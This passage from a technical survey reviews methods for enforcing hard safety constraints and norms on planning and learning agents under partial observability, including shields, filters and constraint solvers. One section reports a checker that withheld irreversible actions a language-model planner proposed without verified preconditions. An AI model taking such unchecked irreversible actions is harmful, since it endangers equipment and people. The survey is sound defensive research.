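Many practical problems have much simpler solutions, and Junges and colleagues look for these first. They use a solver for logical constraints to search for a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone. The solver chooses the policy's actions for each observation, determines which states the agent can then reach, and assigns each of those states a rank. No reachable state may be forbidden, and each must have a possible successor of lower rank. The agent cannot get stuck, because there is always a path of falling ranks to the goal.

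From some supports, an agent needs memory to reach the goal without entering a forbidden cell. In one example, a maze has three passages running south from a corridor. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end at forbidden cells, but all three look the same halfway down. An agent that starts halfway down an outer passage has to go north, then later go south when it sees the same view in the middle passage. A policy without memory can't do both because it can't tell the passages apart.

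Junges and colleagues solve this with shortcuts. They first find a policy that wins from the top of the outer passages. They then add an imaginary action that stands for following that policy from the current position. It leads straight to the goal from the places where the policy wins and to a forbidden state from anywhere else. With this action available, the solver easily finds a plan for the agent halfway down, which is to go north and then take the shortcut. Each round adds newly found policies as shortcuts, so the winning region grows outwards from the goal.

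They tested the method on grid problems with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. For comparison, they ran a standard model checker on the full set of belief supports.

| Task | Hidden states | Belief supports | Time to find one winning policy | Time to compute the region | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a good rock, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | out of time |
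| Cross the grid on limited fuel, 7 × 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 s | 3 s | out of memory |
| Evade a faster agent, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | out of time |
| Keep away from patrols, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | out of time |
| Avoid fixed obstacles, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | out of memory |

The number of hidden states is a poor guide to difficulty. The obstacle task has only 65, yet the model checker could not solve it. An earlier solver-based method was faster on the evasion task, taking 270 seconds to compute one policy, but only after Junges and colleagues had found the best settings by hand.

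Their method starts from simple policies and stops when it finds no more, so it can miss part of the winning region. When it does, the agent is more cautious than necessary, but never unsafe. They report that the method found the largest possible region on their test problems, although the model checker, which is guaranteed to find that region, finished on only three of the twelve.

### Guaranteeing a minimum payoff

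A designer can also express a hard constraint through rewards, by giving disasters a very low payoff and requiring every possible run to earn a minimum payoff. In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017) look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that meet this requirement.

In one example, a robot mines ore that is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. Mined ore is worth 100, halved for each step the robot takes. The robot has a mining mode for each type, which works on that type but causes a catastrophic failure on the other, with a payoff of 0. It also has a safe mode, which works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, and a sensor that identifies the type but takes a step to use.

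If no minimum payoff is required, the robot should use the type 1 mode immediately, for an expected payoff of 45 and a 10% risk of failure. Sensing first always yields 25. If every run must yield at least 5, the best policy is to try the safe mode up to twice and then use the sensor. This policy has an expected payoff of 37 and a worst case of 6.25.

To find such a policy, the planner first computes the payoff *x* that the agent can guarantee from each support:

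$$x_U=\max_a\,\min_o\,\big[R(U,a)+\gamma\,x_{U_{a,o}}\big]$$

The minimum is calculated as if the worst possible observation always arrives, however unlikely it is. For a robot that does not know the ore type, *x* is 25. The planner also tracks how much the robot still has to earn, which doubles after each failed attempt because later payoffs count for half as much. The planner allows an action only if it guarantees at least that amount.

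| Failed attempts in safe mode | Still required | Guaranteed if the robot tries safe mode again | Guaranteed if it uses the sensor | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | both |
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 | both |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 | sensor only |

The robot's belief is the same in all three rows because the safe mode works equally well on both types. A policy based only on that belief could not switch to the sensor at the right moment, so the agent must also track the remaining requirement, as it tracks a monitor's state.

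Guaranteeing a minimum payoff is an awkward way to express a prohibition, because a low payoff can result from delay as well as from failure. The threshold of 5 rules out a third attempt in safe mode, even though safe mode cannot cause a failure. If the designer instead forbade the failure state, the robot could use safe mode until it succeeded, for an expected payoff of 37.5. The guarantee is better suited to norms about outcomes, such as a deadline or a minimum level of service.

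For larger problems, Chatterjee and colleagues add the allowed sets to POMCP. Each node of the search tree stores the exact support and the remaining requirement, and the planner chooses only allowed actions, both when simulating and when acting. POMCP's sampled beliefs may be inaccurate, but this affects only the expected payoff, not the guarantee. On a version of Rock Sample with 10,207 states, preparation took about three minutes and each decision took 0.8 seconds on average. In a task where a robot navigates hallways with traps, raising the guaranteed payoff from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161.

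The exact calculation works only if the agent can observe its rewards, which the two-room agent cannot do. When an agent can't, Chatterjee and colleagues use a lower bound on the guaranteed payoff. The guarantee still holds, but the bound may rule out actions that would have met it.

### Requirements on every belief

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, build a constraint into planning that tolerates some risk. After every possible sequence of observations, the agent must eventually reach a belief that assigns the goal a high enough probability. Until then, the probability of being in an unsafe state must stay below a limit in every belief. Checking this requires the belief's probabilities, not just its support (the set of states with nonzero probability). Because the general problem is undecidable, they plan for a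 bounded number of steps.

In one example, a kitchen robot picks up a cup with its left or right hand. The left hand succeeds with 90% probability and the right hand with 85%, and each has a 10% probability of a collision. The robot must end up at least 80% sure of holding the cup and keep the probability of a collision below 20%. If it uses the left hand and then sees no cup, the probability of a collision rises to 28%, above the limit. The right hand meets both requirements whatever the robot sees. No choice of rewards and penalties for the outcomes would make the right hand the better choice, because the left hand is more likely to succeed and no more likely to collide.

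Wang and colleagues present this as a better guarantee of safety, but the right hand is just as likely to cause a collision. The right hand's advantage is that the robot never becomes too confident that a collision has happened. The robot resembles the agent that avoids a test because an alarm would put it over the limit.

The planner saves time by considering only the *goal-constrained belief space*, which is the set of beliefs that occur in at least one plan meeting the requirements. A solver first proposes a plan for one sequence of observations. The planner then works backwards from the last step and looks for a valid continuation after each observation that the plan does not cover. If there is none, it rules out every plan with the same beginning, and the solver proposes another. In a kitchen with 24 cells and a limit of 20 steps, there were roughly 10²¹ possible plans, but the planner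 checked only about 120 in the largest test. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

### Constraints on whole policies

A hard constraint can apply to a policy as a whole. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate an agent's task from a *moral principle ρ*, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The agent then solves

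$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi)$$

where *V* with the superscript *π* is the value of policy *π*. One of their principles, which they base on divine command theory, accepts a policy only if it has no chance of entering a forbidden state.

Svegliato and colleagues solve the problem as a linear program for agents that can observe their state. Its variables are the discounted numbers of times that the policy takes each action in each state. To enforce the principle, they set the variable to zero for any action that might lead to a forbidden state. The program also requires arrivals at each state to balance departures, so the agent can't enter a state where the principle rules out every action. This excludes dead ends without a separate search. They contrast this method with an "ethical governor", which judges each action as it comes up and considers only the immediate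 step.

The *price of morality* is the largest loss in value that a prohibition causes from any state. In simulations of a self-driving car on three routes, a ban on speeding caused a loss of 15% to 20% of the value of the best unconstrained policy. Adding a ban on driving at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to between 21% and 28%.

They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a car follow a set of rules, once by changing its rewards and once by defining a moral constraint. Every policy built with the constraint followed the rules and was as fast as the rules allowed. Most policies built by changing rewards either broke the rules or made the car slower than necessary. The constraint also took less time to write, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. The study was small, and its rules allowed one expected violation of a speed restriction, so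 it is better evidence for keeping norms separate from rewards than for absolute prohibitions.

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that a designer could model the task as a POMDP, but their linear program would then need variables for infinitely many beliefs. The planner can instead use belief supports, which are finite in number, to decide which actions are allowed, but it must still estimate the value of those actions over the beliefs themselves.

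## What does a shield do, and what does it guarantee?

A planner with a hard constraint works out the allowed actions as part of planning. A shield is a separate component that returns a set of allowed actions to whatever program makes the choice. For a reach-avoid specification it is a function *ν* from belief supports to sets of actions. Every allowed action must lead from one winning support to another, whatever the agent observes:

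$$U \text{ winning and } a\in\nu(U)\;\Longrightarrow\; U_{a,o}\text{ winning for every possible } o$$

The most permissive function of this kind is Allow(*U*), the set used for a hard constraint, so the two approaches can permit the same behavior. The practical difference is that a designer can compute and check a shield before choosing a planner and without knowing the rewards. The same shield then works with any planner or learning algorithm that tracks the support.

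In the hall with the window, the shield allows an agent that does not know where the occupant is only to listen or look. Once the agent has seen that the occupant is on the left, it may also enter the corridor, where it may only open the room on the right. An agent choosing at random from the allowed actions opens the empty room after six steps on average. Without the shield, an agent choosing at random from all its actions opens the occupied room half of the time.

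*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) traces shielding to research on permissive controllers, which return several acceptable actions instead of one. Alshiekh and colleagues developed this idea into the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and correct it. Suppose the agent in the hall would otherwise enter too early. With the first kind of shield, entering is not on the list, so the agent chooses the better of listening and looking. With the second, the agent chooses to enter and the shield substitutes another action, such as looking, so the designer also needs a rule for picking the substitute. If the agent is learning, the shield must report the substitution, or the agent will attribute the results of looking to entering.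 Correction suits agents whose commands are continuous quantities, such as forces, because no shield could list all the allowed ones.

### Guarantees from a partial model

Carr and colleagues give a learning agent a state estimator and a shield. The estimator computes the current belief support from the history, and the agent receives it as an extra input. The shield uses the support to remove actions from the agent's list.

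For an avoid-only specification, Carr and colleagues prove that any policy that keeps to the allowed actions has no chance of entering a forbidden state. This covers every policy the agent tries during training as well as the final one. To guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal rather than listening forever, they require the policy to be fair. A fair policy takes every allowed action infinitely often in any situation it returns to infinitely often. They prove that a fair policy under a reach-avoid shield reaches the goal with probability one, but they give no limit on how long it takes.

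A learner that explores at random is fair, but it may not be once it stops exploring. The shield must also allow the actions an agent needs to reach the goal. A shield that allowed no action in the hall except listening would satisfy the definition, since listening never leaves the winning region, but no agent could reach the goal.

A shield needs no probabilities, so both guarantees hold if the model has exactly the right set of possible transitions. If the model includes some transitions that can't happen, the avoid guarantee still holds because the shield only becomes more cautious, but the guarantee of reaching the goal can fail. For example, if the model wrongly lists a jammed door as one that sometimes opens, the shield may let the agent into a corridor where that door is the only way out. If the model omits a transition that can happen, either guarantee can fail. In the hall, if the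 model leaves out the occupant's movements, the shield would let the agent look, walk down the corridor and open a room the occupant has just entered. These results also assume that the sensor model is correct.

### Tests with learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 hidden states. Five are smaller versions of the tasks Junges and colleagues used to test their method, and in the sixth the agent must intercept a robot before it leaves the grid. Each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five standard deep learning algorithms (DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of soft actor-critic, and REINFORCE) and counted violations for REINFORCE, which updates its policy after complete episodes.

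| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

These are averages over the six tasks for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agent broke the specification in about 63% of its training episodes.

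Carr and colleagues report that agents with only the state estimator still made unsafe choices, though they give no separate count for these agents. The estimator describes where the agent may be now, but the agent can only learn what each action leads to by trying it, including the bad ones. In the obstacle task, the researchers also gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. It still earned much less than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation.

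Even an agent that has learned the risks may accept them. At one point in the obstacle task, an unshielded agent estimated the value of going south at 784, compared with 733 for the next best direction. South was the best move from some positions in its belief support, but from others it could lead to a collision. The agent went south, collided, and received a penalty of 1,000.

Shields also sped up learning in most tasks, because the agent wasted fewer episodes on failures. In the obstacle task, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one could not crash and reached the exit after about 47. The benefit was much smaller in the evasion task, where the shield mostly ruled out collisions that were already very unlikely. An agent acting at random reached the exit only 8% of the time with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

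A shield can also lower performance. In the fuel task, the shield makes the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, but an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking running out.

They also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, to see whether the agent had learned to do without it. After sudden removal, the agent broke the specification in almost half of the remaining episodes. It had never experienced the forbidden actions, so it had no reason to avoid them. For gradual removal, they lowered the probability of applying the shield slowly from 1 to 0, and the agent learned from occasional penalties. They describe agents trained this way as remaining safe, but there were 27 violations in training and 5 afterwards, so the guarantee holds only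 while the shield is applied. Gradual removal may be acceptable if a violation is merely unfortunate, as they suggest, but not if the norm is a hard constraint.

### Limited fuel and batteries

A robot that must never run out of power needs a shield that accounts for its battery. A designer could make the battery level part of the hidden state, but a battery with 1,000 levels would make the model up to 1,000 times larger. Ajdarów and colleagues instead store the lowest battery level at which an action is allowed, one number for each combination of support and action. If an action uses 3 units and may leave the robot needing either 4 or 6 more units to be sure of reaching a charger, the threshold is 3 + 6 = 9.

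A robot could also keep its battery from ever running out by returning to a charger from which it can never be sure of reaching the goal. To rule this out, the algorithm finds such chargers, treats them as broken, recalculates the thresholds, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Until the robot reaches the goal, its actions eventually use power, so a robot that relied on such a charger would run out in the revised model. The thresholds that prevent an empty battery therefore also keep the robot away from dead ends.

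The method assumes that the robot can read its battery level and recognise a charger. Ajdarów and colleagues added the shield to POMCP and compared the combination with POMCP alone, which did not take battery levels into account.

| Task | Never ran out, with shield | Never ran out, without | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, listening right 60% of the time | 100% | 86.8% | 57.3% | 48.5% |
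| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 100% | 61% | 98% | 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 100% | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 100% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

The shielded car reached its goal in only half of the runs because the planner had a limited number of steps. The shield kept the goal reachable, but the planner still had to find a way there in time. The unshielded car did slightly better by taking a quick route with a small risk of running out.

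### Rules with fitted thresholds

All of these shields forbid any action that might lead to a violation, which is too strict when some risk is unavoidable. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) combines an expert's rules with thresholds fitted to the planner's past decisions. The expert writes a rule such as "move fast if the aisle is probably clear", without specifying how probable. A solver then sets the threshold using records of the planner's beliefs and actions. It might find that the robot usually moves fast when the probability of clutter is below 7%.

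The solver looks for the threshold that agrees with as many past decisions as possible, so it can tolerate some mistakes in the records. For example, the two-room agent might almost always wait for a lead of two reports but once open a room after a single report, at a belief of 0.85. No threshold would fit every decision, because the agent listened at that same belief on other occasions. The solver can treat the early opening as an exception and place the threshold between 0.85 and 0.970.

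In this first version, the shield replaces a choice that breaks the rule with one that satisfies it. Mazzi and colleagues tested it on the Tiger problem and on robot navigation. The shield improved the results of a planner that sometimes chose badly because of a wrong setting, even when they had fitted the rule to records containing some of those errors.

A fitted threshold can fail to enforce a norm, because if the planner is reckless most of the time, the threshold will permit reckless actions. The later version, in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023), lets the expert add a fixed limit, such as a maximum collision risk of 5%, which the solver must respect whatever the records show. The shield then removes actions that break the rule before the planner chooses.

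### Building a shield from parts

Large models have so many supports that a single shield is often impractical to compute. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a small shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield covers moves out of that part. If the agent might be in either of two quarters, each shield checks the positions in its own quarter, and the agent may take only the actions that both shields allow.

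For an obstacle grid with 101 states, this reduced the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. The largest model for which they could compute a single shield had 10,368 states, while the method with parts handled one with 49,235 in about 77 minutes. They claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but where they give model sizes, the increase is about fivefold. Agents with these shields had no violations. During training, the agents succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents without one.

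Combining shields this way can leave the agent with no allowed action, as the two-room example shows. Suppose the designer splits the model by the occupant's position. The shield for "occupant left" allows the agent to enter the corridor because, within that part of the model, the right room is certainly empty. The shield for "occupant right" also allows it, because there the left room is certainly empty. An agent that doesn't know where the occupant is may therefore enter. Once it is in the corridor, one shield allows only the right room and the other only the left, so no action satisfies both. The agent hasn't broken the norm, but it has reached a dead end that a single shield would have prevented. Keeping states that the agent can't tell apart in the same part of the model avoids this problem.

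### Correcting a robot's commands

Belief supports are little use to a robot that moves continuously and has noise in every motion, because it could be almost anywhere. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) presents a controller with three layers and represents the belief by thousands of sampled positions. The first layer treats the average position as the true one and steers towards the goal. The second changes that command as little as possible while ensuring that the robot's uncertainty is expected to fall, and measures progress with a function trained by reinforcement learning. The third, a safety filter, makes the smallest further change that keeps enough of the sampled positions, for example 99%, out of the forbidden region.

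They simulated two tasks 100 times each. In both, the robot has to move away from the goal to find out where it is. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal without entering the forbidden region.

| Controller | One-dimensional task | Two-dimensional task |
|---|---|---|
| goal and safety layers | 51% | 5% |
| goal and information layers | 3% | 40% |
| all three layers | 99% | 95% |
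| best of the POMDP solvers with cost limits | 56% | 0% |

The solvers were designed to limit expected cost, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The gains from adding each layer are better evidence for the design. The controller also worked on a real platform that floats on air bearings and locates itself by bumping into walls.

Its formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the filter keeps the robot safe with probability 1 − *δ* between one measurement and the next, the guarantee over *M* intervals is only (1 − *δ*)^*M*. In a simulated version of the bumping task, Vahs and colleagues had to set *δ* to 10%, because with a stricter limit the robot would not move from its starting belief. Over 50 measurements, this guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs. A 95% guarantee would require *δ* to be about 0.1%.

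The guarantee also assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable command, and that a new measurement never makes an acceptable belief unacceptable. The second assumption fails in the two-room example, where an alarm can raise the risk from 15% to 50%. The layers can also conflict. In one run, the robot stood still because the filter blocked the direct route. Vahs and colleagues solved this by having the robot move in the most informative direction if it learned nothing for a second, but they don't guarantee that this always works.

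### Checking a language model's plans

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, protect a simulated Moon robot from mistakes by its planner, a language model. The robot repairs equipment and delivers cargo. A separate program records whether each relevant fact is true, false or undecided. The record starts with a set of trusted facts, and after that only sensor readings and physical evidence can change it, not the inventory list or the language model's statements. The robot therefore never counts a task as finished based on the model's output.

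The program allows a reversible action, such as picking up a part, unless the record shows that one of its preconditions is false. It allows an irreversible action, such as handing over cargo that then locks in place, only if the record shows that every precondition is true. So it applies the certainty reading of a prohibition to reversible actions and the possibility reading to irreversible ones.

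If an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the program finds the least demanding set of checks that would settle them in time. One repair involves removing a module from a live power unit, which permanently damages a connector and requires approval from Earth. A request for approval takes 308.5 seconds, and the Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission. In one run the model proposed the request after 723.5 seconds, too late to get a reply before the Earth set, so the program stopped the mission with the module still in place.

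Huang and colleagues prove that, if the sensors are right, their program never allows an irreversible action whose precondition is false, whatever the planner proposes. They compared it with a program that allows any action unless a precondition is known to be false. With a simple search planner, the permissive program allowed a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. Theirs allowed none in 21,000 trials.

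The language model did need checking. In 58 detailed simulations, it proposed 19 irreversible actions whose preconditions were undecided, and Huang and colleagues inserted four more. The program withheld all 23. Under the permissive rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous, including six attempts to put cargo on an occupied stand.

Most of the withheld handovers delayed the robot only by the 5.7 seconds it took to read a serial plate. Sometimes the delay was much longer, because the robot needs empty jaws to read a plate. In one delivery, it was already holding the cargo and took about eight minutes to put it down, read the plate and pick it up again. The typical run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run of the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under a stricter rule that required proof before every action.

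Real sensors make errors, and 0.72% of readings in the detailed simulations were wrong. Huang and colleagues found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%.

The record is simpler than a belief support because it treats each fact separately. It can't represent that exactly one of two rooms is occupied, so a robot that saw the occupant in the left room would still have to check the right room to know whether it was empty. This can require extra checks but does not make the robot less safe.

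A more serious limitation is that the program classifies actions by what they do when they succeed. Picking up a part counts as reversible because the robot can put it back. But in five of the 58 runs, an item ended up on the ground or elsewhere off its stand, where the robot could not retrieve it, and the planner gave up.

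## What is lost by removing forbidden actions after values are computed?

A shield limits what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the remaining actions by its own estimates of their value. If a planner ignored the norm when it computed those estimates, they include rewards that the agent will never be allowed to collect. This happens when a filter removes forbidden actions only as the agent acts, as in Nickles and Rettinger's proposal to block the last action of a forbidden sequence at certain beliefs. A designer can add such a filter to a finished agent without planning or training again, but the agent may lose more reward than the norm requires.

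### Two routes

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Route A is one-way and ends at a door. Opening the door gives a reward of 10, but with probability 0.3, hidden circumstances forbid this. The agent may open the door only if it knows that doing so is permitted. Route B has no door and gives a reward of 6. The agent can check whether opening the door is permitted, but only at the fork. The check is always correct and reduces the agent's total reward by 3.5. There is no discounting, and an agent that can't open the door can wait in front of it for a reward of 0.

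A planner that ignores the norm values route A at 10 and route B at 6. It values the check at 6.5 because it assumes the agent will then open the door whatever the check shows.

With these values, an agent with a late filter takes route A, which is not itself forbidden. When it arrives, it doesn't know whether it may open the door, so the filter removes that action and the agent waits there forever. An avoid-only shield gives the same result, because waiting at the door breaks no norm.

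A reach-avoid shield, with the goal of opening the door or finishing route B, recognises the door as a dead end for an agent that has not checked. It therefore removes route A, and the agent chooses the check at 6.5 over route B at 6. With probability 0.7 the door is permitted and the agent earns 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. Otherwise the shield blocks route A again, and the agent takes route B for 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. The average is

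$$0.7\times 6.5+0.3\times 2.5=5.3$$

A planner with the norm inside the Bellman equation calculates this figure before acting, so it takes route B for 6.

| Method | First choice | Expected reward | Probability of breaking the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no norm | route A | 10 | 30% |
| late filter or avoid-only shield, values ignore the norm | route A | 0 | 0% |
| reach-avoid shield, values ignore the norm | check | 5.3 | 0% |
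| norm inside planning | route B | 6 | 0% |

The reach-avoid shield and the planner allow exactly the same actions at the fork. The shielded agent does worse only because it overestimates the value of the check.

How much this matters depends on how far the check reduces the agent's return. If the reduction is *c*, the planner that ignores the norm prefers the check to route B whenever 10 − *c* is above 6, so whenever *c* is below 4. Under the norm, the check is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − *c*, or 8.8 − *c*, which is above 6 only if *c* is below 2.8. The shielded agent therefore makes a mistake only when *c* is between 2.8 and 4, and it loses at most 1.2.

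The loss can be much larger if the agent can put off its decision. Suppose it can also wait at the fork for −1 per step. If the norm is ignored, waiting once and then taking route A is worth 9. The shield removes route A, so waiting has the highest value of the remaining actions. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so it never leaves the fork, although the goal remains reachable. Carr and colleagues' guarantee of reaching the goal doesn't apply because it requires a fair policy, and this policy isn't fair.

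### Pruning at the root or throughout the search

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) compares a shield that applies only to the agent's next action with one that applies to the whole search. Both are used with POMCP, which values actions by searching a tree of simulated histories. Both rely on a winning region for a reach-avoid specification, computed with the method of Junges and colleagues.

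With *prior pruning*, the planner checks before each search where each available action could lead from the sampled states. It removes any action that might take the agent outside the winning region, but only at the root of the tree. The simulations can still include forbidden actions at later steps, so the planner has the same problem as the agent at the fork with a reach-avoid shield.

With *on-the-fly backtracking*, the planner checks every simulated step. If an action leads to a set of sampled states outside the winning region, the planner deletes that action's branch at that point in the tree. The remaining estimates come from simulations that obey the specification, which approximates planning with the norm built in.

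Sheng and colleagues tested both methods on grid tasks in which a robot must avoid obstacles, keep its battery from running out, or avoid sampling dangerous rocks. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the target and −1 for each move. The planner ran 40,000 simulations per step, to a depth of 200, and started with 10,000 sampled states. The researchers also divided each grid into parts and computed a winning region for each part, working outwards from the goal. The table gives average returns over ten runs per method, and a dash means computing the winning region took more than an hour.

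| Task | No shield | Unsafe visits without shield | Whole model, root only | Whole model, throughout | In parts, root only | In parts, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 978.9 | 1.0 | 929.9 | 968.1 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 972.0 | 2.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 974.0 | 1.9 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6, battery 8 | 861.4 | 20.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
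| Refuel, 9 × 9, battery 6 | 741.9 | 40.0 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12, battery 8 | −199.0 | 192.1 | – | – | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocksample, 6 × 6, 3 rocks | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8, 4 rocks | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | – | – | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9, 6 rocks | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | – | – | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No shielded planner visited an unsafe state, so the methods differ only in reward. The difference is small in the obstacle tasks, between 3 and 38 points for the whole model, but much larger on the 9 × 9 Refuel task. Root-only pruning averaged −261.6 there, which suggests that few or none of its robots reached the target. Sheng and colleagues explain that root-only pruning can choose actions that look best locally but earn less reward in the long run. A robot that keeps putting off a blocked move, like the agent waiting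 at the fork, would produce such a result.

Ten runs are too few to conclude much about the smaller differences. One run that misses the target lowers an average by about 100, so one or two runs could account for the gap of 144 on the 6 × 6 Refuel task. That gap is only 5 when winning regions are computed in parts. The gap on the 9 × 9 task is over 1,000 in both versions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

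Shielding the whole search sometimes earned more reward than using no shield, as in the 6 × 6 Refuel task (939.9 against 861.4). A prohibition can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain must come from a better search. The shielded planner no longer simulates plans that leave the robot without power. Each decision on this task also took less time, 0.53 seconds compared with 0.84 without a shield.

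Both methods use sampled states to check safety, and Sheng and colleagues warn that the samples may miss an unsafe state. For example, 10,000 independent samples have a 37% chance of missing a state with probability 1 in 10,000. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this problem by using exact supports.

### A filter that makes Pac-Man lose

The same loss occurs when the agent can observe the full state. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pac-Man, a game in which Pac-Man collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while for extra points, but the norm forbids this.

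Neufeld's *normative supervisor* translates the current state and the norms into logical formulas, then derives which actions comply. The supervisor can filter the actions of a trained agent at run time, which Neufeld calls online compliance checking. In *norm-guided learning*, the supervisor is used during training to give the agent a second reward of −1 whenever an action breaks a norm. The agent learns a separate value function for these penalties and uses both functions to choose its actions. Neufeld tried each approach for 1,000 games in a miniature maze with one ghost.

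| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| no norm | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| filter at run time | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| norm-guided learning | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation, but the agent lost more than half of its games. Norm-guided learning barely lowered the score, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. When the two were combined, the agent learned a policy that suited the norm, and the filter blocked nearly all of the remaining violations.

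In a larger maze with two ghosts, the filter alone did little harm. One agent with only the filter won 90.7% of its games with an average score of 1,210, compared with 91.9% and 1,228 for norm-guided learning without a filter. Neufeld thinks the miniature maze was harder because it has few safe places, so Pac-Man had more chances to make a losing move.

Even in the larger maze, Pac-Man won only 13.9% of its games when Neufeld imposed a stricter norm that also forbade it to enter the cells with power pellets. It can win without eating these pellets. One reason for the low win rate is that the forbidden cells created new corners where ghosts could trap it. The other is that the agent's values did not account for the ban. If its best move led through a forbidden cell, the filter removed that move, and the next best was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught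 it.

Neufeld also describes a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road it may not enter. If the filter acts only when the car arrives, the car must commit a violation, either by entering the private road or by reversing, because it cannot lawfully wait as the agent on route A can.

A filter can guarantee that an agent complies with its norms without guaranteeing that the agent keeps acting. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, a 2013 paper by van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, presents an earlier filter for agents such as rescue robots, which may work under different rules on each deployment. One rule might require a robot to report that it has searched a room before it moves to another. The filter works on top of any decision program, where it blocks forbidden actions and can also trigger required ones that the program would not have chosen. Van Riemsdijk and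 colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a norm, but it stops if every available action would break one. They acknowledge that an agent that never did anything would satisfy the same theorem. They therefore define a stronger form of compliance, in which the agent never stops because of a conflict involving its norms, but their filter does not guarantee it.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A filter does better if it can foresee violations. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a trained agent that has begun to break a norm, perhaps because the norm is new. They define a *policy fix* as a changed policy that minimizes the worst-case total penalty for future violations. Among policies with equal penalties, it stays as close as possible to the trained agent's ranking of actions.

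Computing a full fix takes too long for an agent that has to act in real time, so the method plans only *k* steps ahead and replans as the agent moves. It uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. One part of the program proposes a sequence of actions, and another checks whether anything the environment might do could make that sequence break the norm. With *k* = 1, the method amounts to Neufeld's filter, so the results show how much planning further ahead helps.

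The tests used Pac-Man and Gardener, a game in which the agent crosses a 100 × 100 grid and should not trample plants or frogs. In both games, the agent can see the relevant part of the grid. The figures below are for a program that considers everything within five cells of the agent.

| Task | Trained agent alone | Fix with *k* = 1 | Fix with *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, plants killed | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
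| Gardener with frogs, plants and frogs killed | 6.80 | 3.02 | 1.68 |
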